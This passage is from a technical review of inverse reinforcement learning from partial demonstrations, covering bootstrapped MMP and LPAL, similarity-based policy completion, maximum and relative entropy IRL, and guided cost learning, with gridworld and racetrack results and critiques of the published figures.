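Here Mᵢ is the maximum of μᵢ(π′) over all policies π′ in Π_E, and π must satisfy the usual flow constraints. Finding Mᵢ is a planning problem in which feature i has weight 1 and every other feature has weight 0. With k features, the method solves k of these problems and then one linear program, without any iterative rounds.

Since Mᵢ is at least as large as the expert's true count, the learner's value is at least the expert's value plus B, whatever the expert would do in the unvisited states. This holds for any nonnegative reward weights that sum to 1. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, as long as they always take the same action in a given visited state.

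The drawback is that B can now be well below zero, because each target comes from a different possible expert and a single policy may not be able to meet them all. In the river example, one possible driver always takes the tunnel and another always takes the bridge, so both maxima are 1. A learner crosses only once each morning, so the best it can do is use each crossing half the time, which gives B = −0.5.

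### The gridworld results

Boularias and Chaib-Draa tested both methods on grids of 16 by 16 and 24 by 24 cells. The agent could move in four directions, and a move succeeded with probability 0.9. They divided each grid into regions with different rewards and gave the learner one feature per region. The expert followed an optimal deterministic policy, and the learner received 10 recordings of 50 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over 1,000 trials.

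| Grid | Features | Cells per feature | Expert | MMP, plain average | MMP, bootstrapped | LPAL, plain average | LPAL, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.4672 | 0.0000 | 0.4678 | 0.0380 | 0.1572 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 4 | 0.5281 | 0.0000 | 0.5252 | 0.0255 | 0.4351 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 1 | 0.3988 | 0.0537 | 0.3828 | 0.0555 | 0.1706 |
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 9 | 0.5210 | 0.0000 | 0.5217 | 0.0149 | 0.2767 |
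| 24 × 24 | 144 | 4 | 0.5916 | 0.0122 | 0.5252 | 0.0400 | 0.4432 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 1 | 0.3102 | 0.0974 | 0.0514 | 0.0439 | 0.0349 |

In three of the six settings, bootstrapped MMP came within 1 percent of the expert, while MMP with the plain average earned nothing. Bootstrapped MMP was 4 percent short of the expert with 256 features and 11 percent short with 144. (The figure of 0.5252 appears for two different grids, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) Bootstrapped LPAL earned between a third and four-fifths of the expert's reward in the first five settings.

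Boularias and Chaib-Draa attribute the zeros to the small number of demonstrations and say that any other algorithm using the same average would do about as badly. That is probably not the only cause, because Abbeel and Ng's learner also used a plain average and approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories on a much larger grid. The 50-step cutoff may matter as much, because it lowers the weight of any region where the expert stays for long. Bootstrapping corrects both errors at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from filling in the missing actions. A test with much longer recordings would have helped separate the two effects.

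Bootstrapping did worse than the plain average for both MMP and LPAL on the larger grid with 576 features. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that each feature there belongs to a single cell, so the demonstrations provided too little information about the rewards of unvisited cells. Syed and colleagues similarly write that in the extreme case of one feature for every state and action, the learner "knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others."

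But the 256-feature setting also has one feature per cell, and there bootstrapped MMP earned 0.3828, compared with the expert's 0.3988. The difference between the two grids is probably due to coverage. On the smaller grid, the 500 recorded steps could include most of the 256 cells that mattered. On the larger grid, 500 steps could not cover all 576 cells even if the expert never revisited one, and an expert who has reached a good region will return to the same cells many times. Bootstrapping therefore probably had few gaps to fill on the smaller grid, so its result there is not evidence that it can infer rewards in places the expert never went.

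When a feature occurs only in unvisited cells, the learner's starting weights determine how the completed expert responds to it, just as they determined the choice between the tunnel and the bridge. This may be why bootstrapping did worse than the plain average there, though both scores are low and the published averages have no margins of error.

### The racetracks

The racing simulator was a harder test of generalization. Each state consisted of the car's position and velocity. Reaching the finish line earned a high reward, each movement earned a small penalty, and driving off the road or into an obstacle earned a large penalty. The learners received between 2 and 12 recordings.

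Bootstrapped MMP was nearly optimal on both tracks, including the one with random starting positions, where the plain average had failed. Filling in the missing actions made little difference on the track with a fixed starting position, where the plain average was already good enough.

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) describes a similar track with 5,100 states and three features: reaching the finish line, leaving the track, and a constant. If the 2010 tracks were about as large, twelve 40-step recordings covered less than a tenth of the states. The gridworld learner that failed with 576 features may have seen a much larger share of its cells, but a learner with three features can infer from one stretch of road that the expert avoids the edge, and apply the same weight at every other edge.

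LPAL failed on both tracks, with and without bootstrapping. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that it tries to maximize the counts of features that aren't necessarily good, such as hitting obstacles. In the bootstrapped version, the target for the obstacle feature is the largest number of collisions consistent with the recorded actions, and those actions don't rule out an expert who would crash in every unvisited state.

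This problem comes partly from how the features describe the task. LPAL assumes that more of every feature is better, and Syed and colleagues coded the features in their driving experiments to make this true. Their collision feature was 0 when the car touched another car and ½ otherwise. Coding the obstacle feature the same way would have removed the incentive to crash.

For designers who don't know which features are good, Syed and colleagues suggest including the negative of each feature alongside the original. This works poorly with bootstrapping. If the expert's count of a feature could lie anywhere between m and M, the learner must aim for both M and m. Its best compromise is the midpoint, so B can't be higher than −(M − m)/2, and the guarantee weakens as the range of possible expert behavior widens.

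### Testing the assumptions

The derivation of bootstrapped MMP assumes an expert who is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, and the gridworld experts met both conditions. Human experts make mistakes, and the method can magnify them because the completed policy repeats the recorded action every time it reaches that state. If a driver takes a wrong turn in the only recording of a junction, the completed policy will always take that wrong turn there. Suppose a log records 20 junctions once each, and the driver has a 15 percent chance of making a poor choice at each one. There is a 96 percent chance that the log contains at least one poor choice.

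A single mistake can also reverse the inference. If the driver in the river example had taken the ferry by mistake on the one recorded morning, the cost would be zero only for weights that make both the tunnel and the bridge worse than the ferry by at least 1. With several recordings of the same state, the learner could use the observed mix of actions, since the flow constraints allow the expert's known actions to be probabilities. But an expert who mixes good and bad actions isn't optimal, which makes it harder to justify filling the gaps with optimal actions.

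LPAL's guarantee doesn't require an optimal expert, but a suboptimal one can still lead to worse policies. Syed and colleagues tested the original version with an expert who drove fast but made no effort to avoid collisions or stay on the road. Under randomly chosen reward weights, LPAL's policy averaged a value of 8.84, compared with 8.25 for the expert and 9.83 for an algorithm that runs more slowly but has the same guarantee.

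Bootstrapping relies more on known dynamics than copying does, because the learner uses them where it has no demonstrations to check them against. Arora and Doshi say that full knowledge of the dynamics is often unrealistic. Estimating the dynamics from data can work if little about them is unknown. In the 2011 racetrack experiment, Boularias, Kober and Peters gave a model-based learner the list of possible next states, so it had to estimate only the probability that an action succeeds. It drove almost optimally. On a 50 by 50 grid, where the starting position was random and the estimated dynamics were inaccurate, the same method did not learn that the goal was valuable, and its average reward was zero.

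Even when the dynamics are known, the learner must be able to solve the planning problems. Bootstrapped MMP solves two in every round. Bootstrapped LPAL solves one per feature, or 576 for the last row of the table, before its linear program. This is feasible on a grid of 576 cells, but the method is meant for large state spaces. Boularias and colleagues wrote a year later that in large or continuous state spaces, a learner can rarely compute a near-optimal policy for each new reward. The gridworld and racetrack results are therefore evidence about how the method performs when demonstrations cover few states, but much weaker evidence about how it performs when the state space is large.

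The features matter at least as much as any of these, since the learner can generalize from a recording to an unvisited state only through features that the two share. In the gridworlds, the region features were certain to be the right ones because the experimenters used the same regions to define the true reward. But in practice, as *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) notes, good features aren't known in general, and in continuous state spaces the state variables alone are too limited to serve as features. Its method generates candidates from polynomials of the state variables and selects the ones that correlate with the probability of the trajectories. This saves work for the designer, but the demonstrations still determine which features look useful. If a feature never varies in the recordings, such a method can't measure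 its correlation, even if the expert would care about it a great deal in states the recordings don't cover.

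## Can the expert's actions be carried over to similar states?

A learner can also fill the gaps in a partial expert policy without estimating a reward, by finding a visited state that resembles the unvisited one and assuming the expert would act the same way in both. For example, a driver who keeps right on every recorded road probably keeps right on other roads too, whatever the reason. The main difficulty is deciding which states resemble each other.

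### A vote among neighbors

The simplest measure of resemblance is distance, here the fewest steps the agent could take to get from one state to the other. Boularias and Chaib-Draa used a nearest-neighbor vote as a baseline for their bootstrapped methods. For each unvisited state, the learner widens its search one step at a time until it reaches at least one state where it knows the expert's action. If it reaches several at once, it picks the most common action among them.

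On the open gridworlds, the vote did about as well as the expert. It earned 0.4635 per step on the 16 by 16 grid with 16 features, compared with the expert's 0.4672. On the 24 by 24 grid with 144 features, it earned 0.5876, compared with 0.5916. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that these grids have no obstacles, so neighboring cells often have the same best action. For example, moving north or east is right from almost any cell southwest of the best region.

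One of the published results looks wrong. On the 24 by 24 grid with 64 features, the vote earned 0.6334 while the expert, who followed an optimal policy, earned 0.5210. The paper doesn't explain this. A doctoral thesis by Boularias (2010), *Predictive Representations For Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, reports another experiment with the same grid size and number of features, where the vote also scored 0.6334 but the expert scored 0.6407. The paper's 0.6334 probably comes from that experiment. All six of the paper's nearest-neighbor figures appear in the thesis as the rewards that linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) earned when it used the vote to calculate the expert's feature counts, so they may not show how well the vote does by itself.

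The vote did poorly on the racetracks, where neighboring states often need different actions. A car heading for a bend may need to accelerate in one state and brake in the next. Mistakes also set the car back a lot, because leaving the road resets its speed to zero.

In the 2011 racetrack study, Boularias and colleagues found that the vote became optimal after about 100 demonstrations. The IRL methods in that study had only 10, but they also used extra trajectories that no expert had driven, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. At 40 steps each, 100 demonstrations contain 4,000 steps on a track with 5,100 states. The vote probably improved because the demonstrations missed fewer states, rather than because it chose better actions in the states they missed.

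### Matching the local dynamics

Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms*, proposed a measure of resemblance that takes the dynamics into account. A homomorphism is a mapping from one decision process to another that preserves the dynamics. Suppose f assigns to each state s of the first process a state f(s) of the second. It is a homomorphism if, for every state s, action a and state u of the second process,

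P′(u | f(s), a) = Σ P(s″ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s″ that f sends to u. For example, if a street leads to either of two dead-end parking lots with probability ½ each, a homomorphism can merge the lots into one state, which the street then leads to with probability 1.

Finding a homomorphism is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, relaxed the definition. In a soft homomorphism, f(s, u) is a probability, so one state can correspond partly to several others. The condition becomes

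Σ P(s″ | s, a) f(s″, u) = Σ f(s, v) P′(u | v, a)

where the first sum runs over the states s″ of the first process and the second over the states v of the second. On the left, the agent acts and f then translates the result into the second process. On the right, f translates first and the agent acts afterwards. The order must make no difference. A linear program can find the f that comes closest, by making the largest violation of the condition as small as possible. A full homomorphism would also preserve rewards, but Boularias dropped that requirement because the learner doesn't know the reward.

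Mapping the whole state space onto the visited states would require one unknown for every pair of a state and a visited state. Twelve 40-step recordings on a track of 5,100 states could produce 2.4 million unknowns. The "local" version compares only the two states' neighborhoods, the states within d steps of each, and treats any move out of a neighborhood as having no effect. Two states are locally similar if the largest violation is below a chosen threshold.

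The learner then takes the same kind of vote as before, but counts only locally similar states. If it finds none among the states it could reach, it gives every action the same probability. On a racetrack, a car facing an obstacle has much the same local dynamics wherever the obstacle is, so the learner can apply the expert's braking at one obstacle to another.

This measure does not depend on the agent's destination. Two junctions with the same layout are locally similar even if the depot is to the left of one and to the right of the other. Boularias acknowledges that the method has no theoretical guarantee, because in some critical states the local dynamics don't explain the best action. The matching condition can also be too easy to satisfy. If the neighborhood of a visited state contains a state the agent can never leave, mapping every state in the other neighborhood to it gives zero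 error, whatever that other neighborhood looks like.

### How good do the guesses have to be?

The learner can follow the completed policy directly or use it to calculate feature counts for an IRL algorithm. Boularias tested the second option on gridworlds where 30 percent of moves failed, with ten recordings per grid. Boularias completed the expert's policy in several ways, calculated the feature counts from the flow constraints, and gave them to LPAL. The table shows LPAL's average reward per step in five of the twelve settings. "Random actions" means the completed policy chose every action with equal probability in unvisited states.

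| Grid | Features | Expert | Plain average | Random actions | Nearest-neighbor vote | Soft local homomorphism | Expert's full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.4672 | 0.0380 | 0.3825 | 0.4635 | 0.4663 | 0.4692 |
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 0.6407 | 0.0149 | 0.5855 | 0.6334 | 0.6394 | 0.6386 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.3568 | 0.0439 | 0.2814 | 0.2814 | 0.3489 | 0.3553 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 0.6751 | 0.0141 | 0.6234 | 0.6653 | 0.6732 | 0.6751 |
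| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 0.4950 | 0.0528 | 0.4640 | 0.4330 | 0.4876 | 0.4972 |

The random actions help separate two effects that the bootstrapping experiments mixed. They contain no information about what the expert would do, yet across the twelve settings they closed between 76 and 93 percent of the gap between the plain average and the expert's full policy. Most of the plain average's failure on these grids therefore came from cutting the recordings short and ignoring the known dynamics, and only a small part came from not knowing the missing actions. Boularias also blames the finite recordings. The thesis has no such test for maximum margin planning (MMP), so the split might differ there.

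Random actions also did better than bootstrapped LPAL in all six settings with results for both. The comparison is rough because the two publications give different failure rates for the grids, although their figures for LPAL with the plain average are identical. A likely reason random actions did better is that a single policy can match the counts from a random completion, but can't always match bootstrapped LPAL's targets.

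The homomorphism and the vote did about equally well in most settings because nearly all cells of an open grid have the same local dynamics. The homomorphism did better on the two larger grids with one feature per cell. But a vote using straight-line distance earned 0.3114 and 0.4913 there, so some of the difference came from how the vote measured distance.

On the racetracks, the homomorphism's policy clearly outperformed the vote's, earning more reward, leaving the road less often and finishing in fewer steps. But when LPAL used feature counts from either policy, it did worse than the policies did by themselves. It did well only with counts from the expert's full policy. So a completed policy can be good enough to drive with and still give feature counts that lead an IRL method to a worse policy.

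### A bonus for agreement

These methods copy an action outright once they find a similar state. Boularias, Krömer and Peters (2012), in *Structured Apprenticeship Learning*, instead weigh similarity against reward. The designer supplies a graph that links pairs of states likely to have the same best action, such as neighboring cells. In the simplest version, the probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp( w · μ(π) + λ n(π) )

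where w · μ(π) is the policy's value and n(π) is the number of links whose two states have the same action under π. The learner chooses w and λ to make the expert's policy as probable as possible. If λ is zero, the method reduces to maximum entropy IRL, which matches the expert's feature counts while leaving the behavior as random as it can. If the discount factor is zero, planning drops out and what remains is a classifier that tends to give linked points the same label.

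The method is meant to cope with noisy features. Boularias and colleagues trained it on an optimal policy for one 10 by 25 grid and tested it on two others, where they corrupted a feature that marks hazards. The learned weights were 1.2 for a goal cell, −18.0 for a hazard, and 0.28 for each link between neighboring cells with the same action. The noise could raise a safe cell's hazard reading to as much as 0.2, equivalent to a penalty of 3.6. With many such cells, the maximum entropy IRL policy spent most of its time avoiding harmless places, and the graph-based method earned considerably more reward. With little noise, the graph-based method did slightly worse because it sometimes repeated the action from neighboring cells where a different one was better. The experiment provides little evidence about partial coverage because the training example was an optimal policy instead of a few recordings.

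Training takes a lot of computation because the probabilities must sum to 1 over all deterministic policies. With 250 cells and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ of them. Boularias and colleagues considered only policies that differ from the demonstration in at most one state, and training still took 173 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for maximum entropy IRL.

Boularias, Krömer and Peters, in *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies*, added a second bonus for pairs of states where similar actions lead to similar next states. They point out that if the similarity measure is inaccurate, the learned bonuses will be small and the method will fall back on maximum entropy IRL. This protection is weaker when coverage is partial, because the learner estimates the bonuses from the states the expert visited. If the same turn is usually right on neighboring streets in the recordings but not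 in the old town, the learned bonus will be too large for the old town.

In both papers, a simulated robot also learned to grasp objects by their handles from six successful grasps of a single object. The graph linked nearby points on an object's surface. On new objects, the method identified the handles more reliably than maximum entropy IRL without a graph. It also did better than a classifier that used the graph but didn't plan ahead, because the classifier didn't account for whether the fingers would hit the object later in the grasp.

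### Choosing the measure of similarity

In the gridworlds and the grasping task, the designer could guess which states should count as close. *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics* (Melo and Lopes, 2010) derives the distance from the decision process. Such a distance typically makes two states close if the same action leads from each to states that are also close. The learner can then treat imitation as a classification problem. Melo and Lopes report that this method generalized about as well as IRL, with much less computation while the agent is acting. It also generalized better than supervised methods that ignore the structure of the process. However, calculating the distance requires the full dynamics.

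A learner can also estimate similarity from experience. *Case-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Temporal Coherence* (Nüßlein, Illium and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network on the learner's own runs to predict whether one state can follow another within a few steps. The learner uses this network to compare its current state with the states in the expert's recording. If it finds a close match, its reward is the match's position in the recording, so later states are worth more; otherwise it gets a penalty.

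This method uses similarity to carry over a reward instead of an action, and it doesn't need the expert's actions. Nüßlein and colleagues gave it every tenth state from a single recording, which came to about 15 states in a simulated spacecraft landing task. They report near-optimal policies with so little data that methods that imitate the expert step by step failed. The method assumes that the expert is trying to reach a target region. A round trip would give the same street conflicting rewards, a low one early in the recording and a high one late.

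### Similar actions or similar rewards?

The nearest-neighbor vote and the graph bonus assume that the expert's action changes little between neighboring states. Bootstrapped MMP assumes that the reward is the same function of the features everywhere, and allows the planned action to change abruptly. If the destination is a depot in the middle of a street, a car just west of it should drive east and a car just east of it should drive west. The reward for arriving is the same for both cars, but copying the neighbor's action sends one of them the wrong way.

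Carrying over actions works better than generalizing a reward when the features are too specific for a reward to generalize, as with one feature per cell. The published results for the 24 by 24 grid with 576 features may overstate this advantage. They list a reward of 0.2814 for the vote, 0.0514 for bootstrapped MMP and 0.3102 for the expert, but the thesis gives the same 0.0514 for bootstrapped MMP next to an expert score of 0.0849. If 0.0849 is the right expert score, bootstrapped MMP earned about 60 percent of the expert's reward instead of 17 percent, and the vote's result comes from a different experiment. The last row of the table is more reliable evidence, because all its figures come from one experiment. In that row, the homomorphism raised LPAL's reward to 0.4876, only slightly above the 0.4640 it reached with random actions.

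The two approaches also differ in what they require of the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (Boularias and Chaib-draa, 2013) presents bootstrapping through a reward and transfer through homomorphisms as two ways to extend the same demonstrations, and assumes a near-optimal expert and known dynamics for both. Copying an action doesn't require the expert to be optimal, since a consistent bad habit carries over as well as a good one. Optimality matters once the learner infers preferences from the copied actions. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction near home because the depot is that way, and the learner copies the left turn to a similar junction across the river. An IRL method that treats the copy as the driver's own choice may infer that the driver likes whatever lies to the left there.

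Reward features can also include information about local dynamics. Boularias tested this on a track where the expert drove on the right-hand side of the road but the recordings covered only the upper half of the track. The basic features were lane numbers, which differed between the two halves. Bootstrapped MMP learned to value the right-hand lane's number in the upper half. That number doesn't occur in the lower half, so there it took the shortest path regardless of lane. Boularias then added features that predict what the car would encounter after a given action, including whether steering to one side would put it on the grass. This feature has the same value in the right-hand lane on both halves of the track, and with it the learner also kept right on the lower half, where it had no demonstrations. The main difficulty is deciding which predictions to include, since each basic feature produces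 a new candidate for every possible sequence of actions.

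## What can be done when the dynamics are unknown or too large to solve?

Bootstrapping from a partial expert policy requires exact dynamics and a planner that can solve the whole problem twice per round. Many real tasks lack one or the other. A road map gives a route planner exact dynamics, but a world map has hundreds of millions of road segments, which is too many to solve repeatedly. A robot that swings a ball on a string lacks exact dynamics because the string's motion is too hard to model accurately. Most methods for these cases start from maximum entropy IRL.

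### Maximum entropy IRL

Many ways of behaving can match an expert's feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random of them, because it adds no preference that the counts don't imply. Let f(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory τ. Let D(τ) be the probability of the chance events in it, which is the probability of the starting state times P(s′ | s, a) for each step. The model is

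P(τ) = D(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

The normalizer Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best weights make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's, so if the model's trajectories pass more stop signs than the expert's, the weight for stop signs falls.

To calculate its own counts, the learner works backward from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state, then forward from the start to add up the visits. Both passes use the dynamics of every state. The formula is also only an approximation when the dynamics are random, because it overstates the probability of lucky outcomes, as if the driver could choose them. If a turn is equally likely to lead to a clear road or a traffic jam, and a jam lowers the reward by 2, the formula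 puts the probability of a clear road at 88 percent.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS logs from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where the road network has more than 300,000 segments. The predicted routes shared 78.8 percent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 75.3 percent for maximum margin planning. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

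A footnote in the same paper suggests a precursor to bootstrapping, which is to fit the model to the recorded counts, run the resulting policy in the decision process to improve the counts, and fit the model again. As the footnote notes, the problem is then no longer convex, which is also true of bootstrapped MMP.

### A known map with 200 million states

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reduced the computation needed for planning. It split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one. It merged road segments where the driver has no choice of turn, which together with another compression step made training 2.7 times as fast. It also modeled the driver as making soft-optimal choices for the next few segments and then taking the best route. Finding a single best route takes far less computation than adding up all routes. With ten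 soft-optimal steps, the predicted routes were slightly more accurate than those of maximum entropy IRL, and training was 70 percent faster.

Training the global model still took 1.4 GPU-years. The model predicted the driver's entire route correctly 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for a method that used travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

Much of the accuracy came from giving every road segment its own weight, in addition to a neural network that calculates rewards from road features. In the nine test cities, these weights raised the share of correct driving routes from 46.3 to 50.3 percent. But a weight changes only if its segment appears in a recorded trip or in a route that the model predicts. Otherwise it stays at zero, and the neural network supplies the whole reward. The evaluation trips came from different dates but the same road network, so the test provides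 little evidence about roads that nobody drove in the training data.

### Relative entropy IRL

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't calculate Z(w), but it may be able to act in the environment and record what happens. Boularias and colleagues developed relative entropy IRL in 2011 to learn from such recordings.

The method starts from a baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. Let P₀(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under that policy. The learner looks for a distribution P that stays as close as possible to P₀ while roughly matching the expert's feature counts:

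minimize Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / P₀(τ) )

subject to | Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − μ̂_E,ᵢ | ≤ εᵢ for every feature i

The sums run over all trajectories of a fixed length, and the probabilities P(τ) must add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is the relative entropy, which is zero if P equals P₀ and positive otherwise. The tolerance εᵢ allows for error in the recorded counts.

To solve this, attach a multiplier wᵢ to each feature's constraint and a multiplier η to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

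ln( P(τ) / P₀(τ) ) − w · f(τ) + η + 1 = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = P₀(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ P₀(τ) exp(w · f(τ))

The multipliers are the reward weights. If the baseline chooses uniformly among the same number of actions in every state, this is the maximum entropy model again. The learner finds the weights by moving uphill on a concave function, whose slope for feature i is

μ̂_E,ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − εᵢ sign(wᵢ)

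The last term pulls each weight toward zero. A feature gets no weight if the model already matches its count to within the tolerance.

The formula that Boularias and colleagues give for the tolerance can produce very loose values. With ten 40-step demonstrations, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, the tolerance is about 13 for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1. A feature marking a finish line that each run crosses once has a count of at most 1, so it would never get a weight. The experiments probably used a tighter tolerance.

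The middle term of the slope still requires a sum over all trajectories. The learner estimates it by importance sampling, which means drawing samples from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another. It runs some sampling policy N times. Let q(τ) be the product of that policy's action probabilities along a trajectory, and U(τ) the same product for the baseline policy. The environment then produces τ with probability D(τ)q(τ), while the baseline would produce it with probability D(τ)U(τ). To represent P, each sample needs a weight proportional to

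D(τ) U(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / ( D(τ) q(τ) ) = [ U(τ) / q(τ) ] exp(w · f(τ))

The dynamics cancel because they affect both distributions in the same way. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes Z(w) as well, so the estimate is

Σ v(τ) fᵢ(τ) / Σ v(τ), with v(τ) = [ U(τ) / q(τ) ] exp(w · f(τ))

where both sums run over the N samples. Everything in this formula is known to the learner. If it samples from the baseline policy itself, U(τ)/q(τ) is 1 and each sample's weight depends only on its estimated reward.

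### What the samples leave out

The learner no longer needs to know the dynamics of every state, but its sampling policy has to reach the states that matter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the estimate of the normalizer is unbiased if the sampler gives every trajectory a positive probability. A small sample can still miss many of the trajectories that matter.

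For example, an expert racing driver may never leave the track. If some of the sampled runs go onto the grass, the model's count for grass is higher than the expert's count of zero, so the weight for grass becomes negative. If none of them do, both counts are zero and so is the weight. A planner that uses this second reward can cut across the grass at every corner without penalty. The exact dynamics would have shown that the driver could have cut across the grass but chose not to.

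The opposite problem arises when the demonstrations reach a place that the samples miss. If no sampled run crosses the finish line, the model's count for it is zero under any weights, so raising the finish line's weight cannot close the gap with the expert's count. If the expert's count exceeds the tolerance, that weight keeps growing until the algorithm stops.

Long tasks make both problems more likely. With five actions and 40 steps, a random policy has about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of choosing any particular sequence. The learner can do without the expert's exact sequence, but it needs samples with comparable rewards. If one sample's estimated reward is 10 higher than that of the others, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight as each of them, so the average reflects that sample almost entirely.

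### The racetrack, the grid and the ball

The racetrack has 5,100 states, each a combination of a position and one of 25 velocities. Accelerating or braking works 90 percent of the time at low speed but only 20 percent at high speed. The learner received 10 demonstrations of 40 steps and samples from a policy that chose actions at random. Relative entropy IRL and maximum entropy IRL, the model-based learner described earlier, both learned nearly optimal rewards. A version of MMP that used ordinary reinforcement learning as its planner did worse because it had to learn a new policy from samples every time the weights changed.

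On the 50 by 50 grid, the goal was in one corner, each run started in a random cell, and moves failed 30 percent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL earned an average of zero with its inaccurate model, but relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's after only 10 random runs of 100 steps.

This is surprisingly few, since ten such runs visit a given cell only about 0.4 times on average and so probably missed the goal in most trials. The runaway weight described above may partly explain the result. If the demonstrations reach the goal and the samples don't, the goal's weight keeps rising, which happens to be right here. The default of zero would also have been right for the roughly two-thirds of other cells whose true reward was zero. Boularias and colleagues don't list the features they used on this grid, so it's hard to tell how much either effect contributed.

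Both experiments evaluated each learned reward with a planner that knew the true dynamics. This is a fair way to compare rewards, but a learner without the dynamics would still have to find a good policy by trial and error.

The third experiment used ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Positions, velocities and accelerations are all continuous, and Boularias and colleagues didn't try to model the dynamics for IRL. They recorded 17 human movements and used 10 as demonstrations. The other seven, altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup, served as starting points for a search that tested the learned reward. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the search ended in a catch every time across three runs, whereas MMP needed more samples.

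The designers helped the learner considerably in this task by including a feature for the ball being in the cup among its 290 features and by limiting the search to movements close to those a person had already made. The experiment shows that IRL can work without a model of the dynamics, but it provides little evidence about states far from the demonstrations.

### Letting the learner's policy choose the samples

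More samples from a poor sampling policy may not help much. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, changed the policy as learning went on. The best sampler for estimating the normalizer would produce each trajectory in proportion to exp(reward), but the reward is what the learner is trying to find. Their method therefore improves the two together:

1. Run the current policy a few times and add the results to all earlier samples.
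2. Update the reward by comparing the demonstrations with the weighted samples.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move in one round.

The weights account for the samples having come from many different policies. Finn and colleagues also added demonstrations to the samples. They found that without the demonstrations, the objective often grew without bound in small batches.

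Guided cost learning represented the reward as a neural network that used the robot's state directly, without hand-designed features. On a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, it placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while relative entropy IRL with the same kind of network never succeeded. In pouring almonds from one cup to another, guided cost learning succeeded in 85 percent of trials and relative entropy IRL in 10 percent. In simulation, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't improve them, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

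This loop uses the current reward to produce the learner's behavior, then uses that behavior to improve the reward. The learner's behavior has the same role as the best alternative policy in MMP. The loop resembles bootstrapping, but no step completes the expert's policy while holding the recorded actions fixed.

The samples also concentrate where the current reward is high, so the learned reward is accurate mainly near good trajectories. Finn and colleagues reused a reward learned for the pouring task to train a new policy for a different cup position. This policy succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when reward learning continued during practice with the cup in its new position. For the dish-rack task, the learned reward carried over to new positions with no loss of success.

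Choosing good samples is still difficult. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and also estimates the normalizer by importance sampling. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) calls generating a representative set of non-optimal trajectories a key challenge.

Theoretical guarantees for learning from samples also depend on coverage. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method finds a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, apart from any error due to the choice of features, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that a simulator can start from any state and action, and that the learner's policies never visit a state too rarely compared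 with the best policy for the current reward. The second condition holds if a run has some chance of starting in every state, but the ratio of the best policy's visits to the learner's can still be very large. With 5,100 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.99, the only general limit on this ratio is 510,000.

### Expert bootstrapping

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* uses "bootstrapping" in a different sense, the usual reinforcement learning one of using one value estimate to improve another. It aims to speed up the reinforcement learning that many IRL methods repeat after each change to the reward.

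Such a learner stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on batches drawn from it. The paper's first change is to fill half of each batch with the expert's recorded steps, so the learner sees well-rewarded states before it can reach them by itself.

The second change affects the target for the learner's value estimates. Normally this target is the reward for a step plus the discounted value of the next state, which depends on what the learner would do there. Early in training the learner often chooses badly, so the target is too low. For a recorded step, the expert's next action a_E is available as well. The paper combines it with the learner's own choice a_L and estimates the value of the next state s′ as

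α log( exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, a_L)/α) )

which is never less than the higher of the two Q values. The constant α controls how closely the result follows the higher one.

The table shows how many training rounds a maximum entropy learner needed to reach 70 percent of the expert's performance on four simulated walking and running tasks.

| Task | Original | Expert steps in the buffer | Expert next actions as well |
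|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

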